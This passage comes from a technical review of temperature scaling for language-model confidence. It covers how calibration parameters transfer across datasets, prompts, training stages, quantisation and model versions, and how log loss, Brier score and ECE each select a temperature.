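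On a development set of 255 other support questions, these temperatures lowered smooth ECE from 0.051 to 0.034. On 2,311 examples of the held-out questions, they raised it from 0.027 to 0.045. Teke suggests this probably happened because predictions on the validation data were mildly overconfident, while those on the held-out questions were at a different confidence level, so the same softening lowered their confidence too much.

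Unfamiliar questions can't fully explain the increase in error, because the next two versions trained on those four questions and their temperatures still raised the error on the same examples, from 0.036 to 0.077 and from 0.036 to 0.064. The released version's temperature of 1.26 was too strong for support questions, yet it left the model somewhat overconfident on the full benchmark of seven kinds of task. These results call for some caution because Teke computed no intervals for the changes, and because one person answered the development questions while AI models decided most of the benchmark's answers.

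Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, ran a wider test on the same kind of model. They fitted three temperatures per model, one for each question type, on 3,884 questions held out from their training data. They then applied them to OpenDecisions, a separate set of 2,352 questions. Their score runs up to 100 and averages a measure of accuracy and a measure of calibration:

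| Model | Fitted T (choice, yes/no, rating) | Score without T | Score with T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B, no further training | 5.96, 7.24, 7.24 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B, no further training | 3.84, 4.67, 5.68 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 1.01, 0.83, 0.77 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.86, 0.79, 0.76 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

The large temperatures transferred well, but those below 1 did not, although the loss for the 27B model is too small to mean much. Geuter and colleagues then set every fitted temperature below 1 to exactly 1.

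That rule protects against too much sharpening but not too much softening. Jev, a commercial decision model, had fitted temperatures of 1.73, 0.69 and 2.37. Even with the 0.69 raised to 1, its score still fell from 80.1 to 78.8.

A temperature that helps overall can also hurt on particular tasks. For Gemma 4 31B without further training, it raised the score on questions about combined policy rules from 73.2 to 83.4, but lowered the score from 100 to 94.3 on pairs of questions that differ by a negation and from 76.3 to 52.5 on 35 questions with exactly known probabilities. The model had already answered all the negation pairs correctly, so softening its predictions could only lower that score. Part of the loss on rating questions comes from the scoring method, which takes the average of the predicted distribution as the model's answer. Softening pulls that average towards the middle of the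 scale.

The choice of calibration questions may explain the temperatures below 1. Those questions came from the same pool as the training data, and a fine-tuned model is likely to do unusually well on such questions. For their later models, Geuter and colleagues fitted the temperature on whole families of tasks that were absent from training, and every temperature came out between 1.01 and 1.57. They had also changed the training data and the length of training, so the new calibration questions may account for only part of the difference.

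Sharpening transferred badly in medical imaging too. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted a temperature for each condition on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applied these temperatures to another collection, MIMIC-CXR. ECE did not improve consistently. Temperatures below 1 made the models more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones, and an average measure such as ECE can hide this.

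### Predicting a temperature without labels

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to set a separate temperature for each new task without labelling any of its questions. The method learns from many labelled tasks which temperature suits which kind of question, then predicts the new task's temperature from its questions. (The first author is Maohao Shen, not the Jianru Shen of the eleven-model study.)

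A small network takes the language model's internal representation of a question and outputs a temperature. The method averages these outputs over a batch of questions from one task and divides all the logits in the batch by the average. During training, it adjusts the small network to reduce the log loss against the known answers, then moves on to a batch from another task. A mild penalty discourages temperatures close to zero or very large. For a new task, the method needs only unlabelled questions, and it uses the average of the network's outputs as the temperature for the whole task.

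The main test used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and the 57 subjects of MMLU. Each subject in turn played the part of the new task, with the other 56 as training data:

| Correction | Mean ECE | Mean log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 1.205 |

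The last row is an optimistic benchmark because its temperature was fitted to the test subject's own labels. The ordinary borrowed temperature achieved 71% of that benchmark's improvement in ECE and 91% of its improvement in log loss. Thermometer achieved 92% and 97%, respectively.

This is much better transfer than between ARC and TruthfulQA. The MMLU subjects differ in content but share a format, with four options per question, and the uncorrected model was strongly overconfident on average. A borrowed temperature could therefore be well off the best value and still improve calibration. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, Thermometer's advantage over the borrowed temperature for the same model was within the noise. For another model, FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer had the lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks.

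Thermometer also worked for free-form answers, after the researchers turned each into a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was correct. Mean ECE over six datasets was 0.127 without correction, 0.071 with a borrowed temperature, 0.065 with Thermometer and 0.029 with a temperature fitted on each dataset's own labels. On these datasets, Thermometer was only slightly better than a borrowed temperature, and its mean ECE was more than twice that of the fitted temperatures.

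Shen and colleagues found that, on MMLU, Thermometer beat a temperature fitted to the new task's own labels only when there were fewer than about 30 labels. Thermometer needs labels from many other tasks, and its error fell sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, then more slowly. One averaged temperature per task worked slightly better than a separate temperature for each question, in line with the mixed results for input-dependent temperatures.

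Later methods predict more than a temperature. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a calibrator called CalibFormer on many datasets and applies it to unseen ones, using the 5 to 15 worked examples in the prompt. A reduced version that received only the model's confidence and whether its answer was correct still beat temperature scaling. Training on half as many datasets noticeably raised ECE, so variety in the training tasks matters here too.

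*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested TAC, a learned correction, on question sets other than the one it was trained on. On average, TAC lowered ECE by 13.9 points compared with the raw scores, a smaller drop than when it was trained on the target set. Transfer between TriviaQA and SciQ was fairly stable, but transfer to or from PopQA was weaker. The paper recommends training on the target task where labels exist and using a correction trained on another task where they don't.

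### Parameters that carried over

Some tuned parameters keep their value from one dataset to another. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) used a temperature to turn the similarity between texts into a position on a survey scale. The researchers left out one of eight topics at a time, chose the temperature on the other seven, and got 0.15 in seven of the eight rounds. Across the left-out topics, 62% of the answers landed on the exact scale point, compared with 67% when the temperature was chosen on all the data. Some of the stability comes from overlap, since any two rounds share six of their seven topics. This temperature also differs from a calibration temperature because it is used to place answers on a scale, not to estimate whether they are right.

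A result described as transfer can also be refitting. *Baszta* (2026) fitted temperatures for a Polish classifier of unsafe text on 172 examples from a new dataset. It reports that temperature scaling transferred to that dataset, where Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both fitted on the old data, had failed. The measure was F1, which scores the classifier's decisions, not its calibration.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, give a clearer case of good transfer. They asked language models to predict how a group, such as Democrats or the people of a certain country, would answer survey questions. A model can express its prediction through the probabilities of the answer letters or by writing out percentages. The written percentages had a shape closer to the real survey results, but their most likely answer often differed from the one the model would actually give. Liu and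 colleagues therefore blended the two with a weight w:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{written}}$$

They fitted w on one of three survey datasets and used it on another. Their score adds credit for agreement with the model's own top answer and subtracts the distance from the real survey distribution. Across six models, the transferred weights scored close to weights fitted on the target dataset and nearly always scored higher than either distribution alone. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the OpinionQA dataset, where the letter probabilities alone scored 0.665 and even the blend fitted on that dataset scored 0.643.

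For GPT-4.1, the weight was stable, at 0.24, 0.20 and 0.23 on the three datasets. For Llama-3.1-70B, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.70, but the transferred weights still worked because the score changes little over a wide range of weights. There is less room for error in a calibration temperature when the required correction is small.

A temperature only stretches or flattens one distribution, whereas the weight blends two and can change the top answer. If the letter probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the written ones are 0.3 and 0.7, the blend favours the first option at w = 0.75 and the second at w = 0.25. Fitting w also requires no survey results or correct answers, because its objective uses only the model's two distributions. However, Liu and colleagues used the survey results from all three datasets to choose another setting, which controls how strongly the blend must follow the model's own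 top answer. The target dataset was therefore not entirely new, though replacing that setting with its average over the six models hardly changed the scores.

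## Experiments that change the prompt or the model

A temperature can also stop being valid while the questions stay the same, if engineers reword the prompt, replace the model with its successor, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The most direct test would be to fit a temperature before such a change and apply it afterwards, but most experiments only measure how much the calibration error changes. Those measurements are still useful because the right temperature depends on the size of the error as well as its direction. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time on two-option questions needs T = 1.6 if it gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and T = 2.6 if it gives 90%.

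### The chat template and the owner of an answer

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A chat model then usually receives its questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the template. They tested six open-weight models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. The table gives ECE:

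| Model | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with the template, so its ECE of 0.42 means it was almost certain of every answer. Most of the reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests the test had only 285 questions. The template's effect on any one model could therefore be noise, but the template raised ECE in all six.

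The models were already overconfident, and the template made them more so. If we treat Llama 3.1 8B's averages as single two-option forecasts, the right temperature rises from about 1.8 without the template to 2.2 with it. Keeping 1.8 with the template would leave the model about 4 points overconfident, compared with 17 points uncorrected. When the researchers asked the models whether an answer was true and used the probability of "true" as confidence, the template lowered ECE in three of the six models and raised it in the others. A correction for the template that works for one confidence measure may therefore be wrong for another.

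The template also marks who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a four-option question with one option given as the answer, in either the model's turn or the user's. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was right. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 by a stated percentage, and 27 by a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

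Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence should average 25% per option. Depending on the method, it averaged 34% to 61% when the answers appeared as the user's and 50% to 79% when they appeared as the model's. The models were overconfident in both cases, but by different amounts. Lowering a confidence from above 50% to 25% would require an intercept.

The comparison is imperfect because the models had not chosen the answers attributed to them, and the question about percentages changed from "your answer" to "the answer" when the speaker changed. The effect also depends on the task. Qwen3 30B's stated percentages were 35 points higher for answers attributed to it on MMLU, but less than 1 point higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

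### Prompt style and wording

Larger changes to a prompt can have much larger effects. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked twelve open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs as the answer key. They compared five prompt styles, from bare variable names to worked examples with reasoning. Their version of ECE averages the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so the table gives its square root, in percentage points. It covers stated confidence on Hepar2, a graph of 70 variables about liver disease:

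| Model | Names only | With definitions | Reasoning first | Worked examples | Examples and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73 | 74 | 19 | 36 | 33 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | 20 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78 | 78 | 20 | 28 | 33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70 | 54 | 27 | 10 | 25 |

No prompt style was best for every model and graph, and the best style also depended on the kind of confidence. Asking Gemma-4-E4B to reason first reduced the gap for stated confidence from 73 points to 19, but raised it for token-based confidence from about 5 points to 97. The increase was probably because the token probabilities then favoured "yes" for nearly every pair of variables, although only 2.5% of the pairs have a direct link.

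A squared gap doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but its accuracy sometimes does. On the largest graph, Gemma-4-E4B had a gap of 72 points with names only and 71 points with worked examples. With names only, it was right on at least 80% of pairs, so a gap that large must mean severe underconfidence. With worked examples, it was wrong on about 69% of pairs, so the gap must come largely from overconfidence. The two prompts therefore needed opposite corrections, even though their ECE was almost the same.

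No temperature would have made this model's stated confidence useful, because its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones just 14% of the time with names only and 4% with worked examples. The model may have answered "no" with a low number to mean that a link was unlikely, and the scoring then counted that number as low confidence in a correct answer. If so, rewording the request or interpreting the number differently would help more than rescaling it.

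Small rewordings of the prompt matter less. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with four wordings of an instruction to answer an MMLU question with a letter only. The uncorrected ECE ranged from 10.2% to 13.3%. Fitting a separate temperature for each wording on labelled questions reduced it to between 1.4% and 1.9%.

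Luo and colleagues do not report those temperatures or test the temperature for one wording on another. If the model was overconfident throughout and right about 69% of the time, as in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the temperatures would lie between roughly 1.7 and 1.9. Using the lowest temperature on the worst wording would leave an error of 2 to 3 points, so one temperature would probably have worked for all four wordings. This fits the small changes Shen saw after rewording a prompt, though both results concern overconfident models on multiple-choice questions.

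### Why training for reward raises confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scorer rewards them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In preference training, the scorer is usually a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gives answer k a probability of p_k, the answer earns an average reward of r_k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, then the best probabilities after training are

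$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,e^{r_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

Suppose the original model is calibrated on two-option questions, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward for an answer is then the chance that it is right, so r_k = p_k. Training adds (2p − 1)/λ to the logit of an answer with probability p. With λ = 1/3, the effect is:

| True chance of being right | Confidence after training | T that would undo it |
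| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 1.6 |

Even a fair reward therefore produces overconfidence, because it depends on the model's answer and not on the probability the model assigns to it. A single temperature, T = 2.1, would almost correct the overconfidence here, bringing the four confidences back to 0.62, 0.78, 0.90 and 0.97. A weaker penalty would need a higher temperature, and rewards that depend on something other than correctness could distort confidence in ways that no temperature can correct.

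Real rewards do depend on other things, such as how an answer is phrased. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model and reports average scores of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that express certainty and −1.86 for answers that express doubt. Training on such scores would discourage a model from admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

### From one temperature to many

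GPT-4 lost calibration in post-training, as OpenAI reported in 2023. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had already described the same problem in a preference-trained model, which looked very miscalibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem on several independent tasks. This is some of the best early evidence for a single global temperature, but Kadavath and colleagues called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not repair.

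Another possible solution is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its model probabilities, even after temperature scaling. This result doesn't hold in every set-up. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models for a percentage for each of the four options, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71, higher than for the same models' letter probabilities. Their test included every wrong option, so a habit of stating high numbers greatly raised the error.

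Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures of around 6 to 7 for Gemma 4 31B and close to 1 for a fine-tuned Qwen model, so these later models do not share a temperature near 2.5.

To find the reason, Luo and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, layer by layer, on MMLU. When the two versions chose the same answer, their internal predictions stayed similar, and the post-trained version was mainly more confident at the end. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Only the first pattern resembles the simple sharpening that temperature scaling can reverse.

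Even so, one temperature fitted on labelled questions from the same dataset worked well. On MMLU, it lowered ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma 3 27B kept more error, with ECE falling from 23.8% to 5.2%. On MedMCQA, the medical exam set, a separately fitted temperature lowered Gemma's ECE from 37.1% to 6.9%.

Luo and colleagues also propose fitting a new temperature without labels, using the better-calibrated base model as a reference. Their method matches the post-trained model to the base model on two measures: final confidence, and how steadily the model settles on an answer across its layers. It gives the second measure more weight when the models diverge sharply. On MMLU, the resulting ECE was 2.9% for Llama and 5.2% for Gemma. On MedMCQA, Gemma's ECE was 12.9%, nearly twice the ECE after fitting with labels. The method requires access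 to both models' internal states, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

Users often train a model further on examples of their own task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports how this affects calibration in six models, from BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on three tasks: translation into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and maths problems. Twelve measures of confidence were used, giving 216 combinations of model, task and measure. Calibration got worse in 112 of them (significantly in 43) and improved in 104 (significantly in 47).

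"Calibration" here means how well confidence ranks better outputs above worse ones. The score is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs improves quality as much as discarding the worst ones, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. Dividing all confidences by a temperature doesn't change this score if their order stays the same. The experiment therefore measures a loss of ranking quality that refitting a temperature usually can't fix, and it doesn't show how the best temperature changed.

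Some of the change probably comes from the models learning to do the task at all. Before fine-tuning, they often continued the text instead of attempting the task. Comparing the first round of training with the last avoids that problem. In that comparison, the score fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of the drops were significant. Some individual drops were still large, up to 0.29 from one round to the next.

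After fine-tuning, confidence measures based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while those based on agreement between repeated outputs tended towards underconfidence. In one example, before fine-tuning a model gave a correct answer about lightning with a confidence of 0.39, and afterwards it gave an incorrect one with a confidence of 0.70. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. An engineer who fine-tunes a model should therefore check whether confidence still separates good answers from bad ones before fitting a new temperature.

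### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The old calibration may not suit a quantised copy, even though the copy often has the same name and nearly the same accuracy as the original. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of eight language models with the originals on nine benchmarks. Depending on the quantisation method, ECE was worse in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-benchmark combinations and the same or better in the rest. Whether confidence rose or fell depended on the task.

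In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident than the originals, but Mistral-7B's confidence dropped by 10% on one dataset. Lower confidence can improve the calibration of an overconfident model, but a temperature fitted to the original would then lower the 4-bit model's confidence too much. Earlier work summarised in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit models gave less probability to the correct answer, especially on questions where the original was already uncertain.

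The clearest case for re-tuning comes from models that match images with text, which multiply their scores by a stored number that works like an inverse temperature. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that the stored value was no longer right after quantisation, and that re-tuning it helped most where calibration had worsened most. Quantisation tended to improve calibration in models trained on carefully selected data and worsen it in those trained on noisy web data. Quantising the part that processes text was especially harmful and nearly doubled the calibration error.

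Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B at a sampling temperature of 0.6 spread its next-word probabilities as widely as the original did at 0.74. Lowering the copy's temperature helped only for words where both versions had the same first choice. Where quantisation had changed the first choice, a higher temperature brought the copy closer to the original. The best temperature also differed between models and quantisation methods, so no fixed conversion between precisions would work.

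Re-tuning can correct a quantised model's confidence but not its answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of correction methods on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the quantised models chose a different answer from the originals about 18% of the time, and changing the temperature cannot restore the original answers. Recalibrating the quantised model can still be enough if the goal is to limit errors rather than reproduce the original's answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used data from the same precision as the deployed model to set thresholds for when the model should answer. The error rate stayed below the 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 16-bit thresholds were not tested on the 4-bit models.

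### Reasoning effort

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares answers with and without reasoning in models that take both images and text. Reasoning worsened the ECE of token-based confidence in most cases. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. A plausible reason is that the final answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning already written, so its tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong.

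The ECE of agreement between repeated answers, by contrast, improved with reasoning in all 16 pairs of model and dataset. Token-based confidence was the best-calibrated of the three measures in 13 of the 16 pairs without reasoning, but agreement was the best in 13 with reasoning. Someone who turns reasoning on may therefore need to switch to a different confidence measure as well as re-tune the temperature.

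Evidence on longer reasoning is thinner. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked how confident experts were in each, from "low" to "very high". With larger thinking budgets, the model increasingly overestimated the experts' confidence. This provides little evidence about the right temperature, which depends on the model's confidence in its own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the model's stated confidence in its own answers as inflating during reasoning. But it sets the amount of reasoning through instructions in the prompt, so both change together.

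Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models track difficulty better than others, but they compared different models, whose training differs in many ways. The experiments above varied the reasoning of a single model, so their results don't contradict that finding. None of these studies reports what happens when someone fits a temperature at one effort setting and uses it at another.

### New versions and silent updates

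Providers regularly replace a model with a newer version, sometimes without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviews both the evidence that deployed models change without notice to users and the methods for detecting such changes. The precision a model runs at can also change, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that users of a commercial interface typically can't control it. No published study seems to have measured a model's confidence before and after a silent update.

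The closest evidence comes from language models that grade texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares essay grades across five model version changes. Grading severity shifted in all five, and the direction of the shift varied even within one model family. Agreement with the reference grades rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so the effect of the first update would not have predicted the effect of the second.

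In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching the judge model's version reversed more verdicts than rerunning the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. For one pair of commercial versions, refitting the new version's scores on shared examples cut disagreement near the decision boundary to 19%. These scores are grades, not confidences, but users often set thresholds on both, and an update can make either threshold wrong in the same way.

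The table summarises the measured effects of each change:

| Change | Observed effect on calibration | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the chat template | Token-based ECE rises by 2.7 points on average; overconfidence grows | Moderate: same sign in six models, but probably few questions |
| Showing an answer as the model's own instead of the user's | Confidence rises by 16 to 27 points on average; overconfident either way | Strong: six open-weight models on several tasks, and GPT-5.2 on one |
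| Rewording a short instruction | ECE varies from 10.2% to 13.3%; no sign of a change in direction | Weak: one model and one benchmark |
| Changing the prompt style | Typical gap for stated confidence changes by about 60 points for one model on one graph; direction can reverse | Strong for size; weaker for direction, inferred from accuracy for one model |
| Post-training a base model | ECE rises by 13.1 points on average, towards overconfidence | Strong: several model families and training methods |
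| Fine-tuning on a task | Ranking by confidence worsens in 112 of 216 cases and improves in 104 | Strong that it changes; no measurement of the best temperature |
| Quantising to 4 bits | ECE worsens in 58% to 67% of cases; direction depends on the task | Strong: eight models and nine benchmarks |
| Turning reasoning on | Token-based confidence usually gets worse and agreement better | Moderate: models that take images and text |
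| Increasing reasoning effort | Some signs of growing overconfidence | Weak: indirect measures or simultaneous prompt changes |
| Moving to a new version | Grading severity shifts in either direction | Indirect: grades, not confidence |
| Silent update | Unknown | No measurements found |

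## How the best parameter depends on the target metric

The best temperature depends on which score is being improved, even when the model, prompt and questions stay fixed. It also depends on what the confidence is meant to describe, such as whether one particular answer is correct or how likely the model is to solve the question at all.

### When log loss and the Brier score disagree

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calls log loss and the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. If some temperature makes every probability exactly right, it is therefore the best temperature under both scores. Otherwise, the best temperature can differ between them.

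Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, half with a confidence of 0.99 and half with 0.70. It gets 47 of the first 50 right, so it makes three very confident mistakes, and it gets 40 of the other 50 right. The surer answers need T = 1.67 and the less sure ones need T = 0.61. The table shows the compromises:

| Fitting target | Best T | Surer half (94% right) | Less sure half (80% right) | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
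| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.700 | 0.406 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| Log loss | 1.36 | 0.967 | 0.651 | 0.395 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Brier score | 0.61 | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.475 | 0.110 | 0.030 |
| Mean confidence equal to accuracy | 0.80 | 0.997 | 0.743 | 0.429 | 0.111 | 0.057 |

On the same 100 answers, softening improves log loss, while sharpening improves the Brier score. They differ because the two scores penalize the three confident mistakes differently. Raising T from 1 to 1.36 lowers the confidence in those three answers from 0.990 to 0.967, which reduces their total log loss by 3.5 and adds 2.5 on the other 97 answers. The same change reduces the total Brier penalty on the three mistakes by only 0.13, because 0.967 squared is nearly as large as 0.990 squared, and adds 0.65 on the other 97.

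The fitting conditions show this in general. Log loss, as before, makes the errors p − a (rescaled confidence minus outcome) cancel when each counts in proportion to its logit z. The Brier score multiplies each term by a further factor:

$$ \sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,(p_i-a_i)=0$$

The extra factor p(1 − p) in the Brier fit is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.70 and 0.0099 at 0.99. Before any correction, an answer from the 0.99 half counts 5.4 times as much as one from the 0.70 half in the log-loss fit, but only a quarter as much in the Brier fit. If the answers in the 0.70 half had been right about 62% of the time, T = 1.67 would have corrected both halves and been the best value for both scores.

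In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a single multiplier fitted by log loss improved log loss but worsened the Brier score.

Other proper scores select different values of T. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) derive a score from the choice between answering and abstaining. A right answer with confidence s earns s, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches 1. The score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. On the 100 answers above, it would select T = 1.45, which gives slightly softer probabilities than the T selected by log loss.

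The example exaggerates the usual gap because it combines overconfidence in one half with underconfidence in the other. When a model is overconfident throughout, the best temperatures for different metrics tend to be close. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, fitted temperatures by log loss and by ECE for six combinations of image dataset and network. The two values never differed by more than 0.09. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 they were 1.438 and 1.524, which would lower a confidence of 0.90 in a two-option prediction to 0.82 or 0.81. A large gap between the two fits suggests that one temperature does not suit all the data.

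### Why ECE is an unsteady target

The temperature that minimizes ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. In the example, it is T = 0.61 if the two halves fall into separate bins. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, it is T = 0.80, where ECE is zero even though the surer answers are overconfident by 5.7 points and the others underconfident by the same amount. With separate bins, ECE also has a second, shallower minimum at T = 1.67, where the surer half is exactly calibrated. A search that starts from high temperatures could stop there. Log loss is convex in 1/T, so it has no such second minimum.

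Real data show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Five binning rules gave ECEs between 0.133 and 0.156 for the same published confidences in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly states confidences such as 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin edge can reassign a large share of the answers. Changing T also moves whole clusters of answers across bin edges, which makes ECE jump.

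Small samples bias ECE upward. In a bin of 20 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model's measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average, just by chance. With 200 answers, the average gap is about 2 points. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. ECE therefore falls as the sample grows even if the model's calibration stays the same, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. ECEs from samples of different sizes are not comparable, and a temperature chosen for the lowest ECE on a couple of hundred answers may partly fit noise.

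Mattei and Loureiro describe a simple method that uses no bins, which Clarté and colleagues call expectation consistency. It picks the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. It is competitive with minimizing log loss in practice and does better in some synthetic tasks. But it sets only the signed gap to zero, so it picks T = 0.80 in the table, where two errors cancel.

For most purposes, log loss is a safer fitting target than ECE, though ECE is still worth reporting afterwards on separate data. If a few answers with extreme confidence may be mislabelled, that is a reason to prefer the Brier score, because a single wrong label at 0.9999 confidence adds 9.2 to the total log loss but only 1 to the total Brier score.

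### Rankings and thresholds

The choice of temperature doesn't affect every metric. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the confidences. Any strictly increasing correction keeps that order and leaves AUROC unchanged. Such corrections include temperature scaling of two-option answers and Platt scaling with a positive slope.

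The same is true of the trade-off between coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the error rate on those it answers. If the model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, it answers the same questions and makes the same mistakes before and after scaling. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) puts this in terms of log loss, which splits into a calibration error and a part that measures how well the confidences separate the outcomes. Temperature scaling doesn't change the second part in the two-option case, so any improvement in expected log loss comes entirely from a lower calibration error.

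Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, shows that temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error without making a model's decisions more accurate. Six open-weight models decided whether to flag content from seven safety benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decisions or the order of the confidences. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless content, and it would do so at any temperature.

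With more than two options, scaling can sometimes change how questions rank by confidence. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note that one earlier study found temperature scaling could help a model decide when to abstain, while another argued that calibration could hurt. They treat ranking error as a separate source of loss, which rescaling rarely reduces. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) likewise found that temperature scaling made a negligible difference to the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

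Separate temperatures for separate groups keep the order of answers within each group, but they can move all of one group's answers above or below another's. The per-type correction changed the ranking this way, which let Laya answer far more questions at the same error rate. Rabanser and Papernot also found that corrections improve the ranking much only when they use more information about the input.

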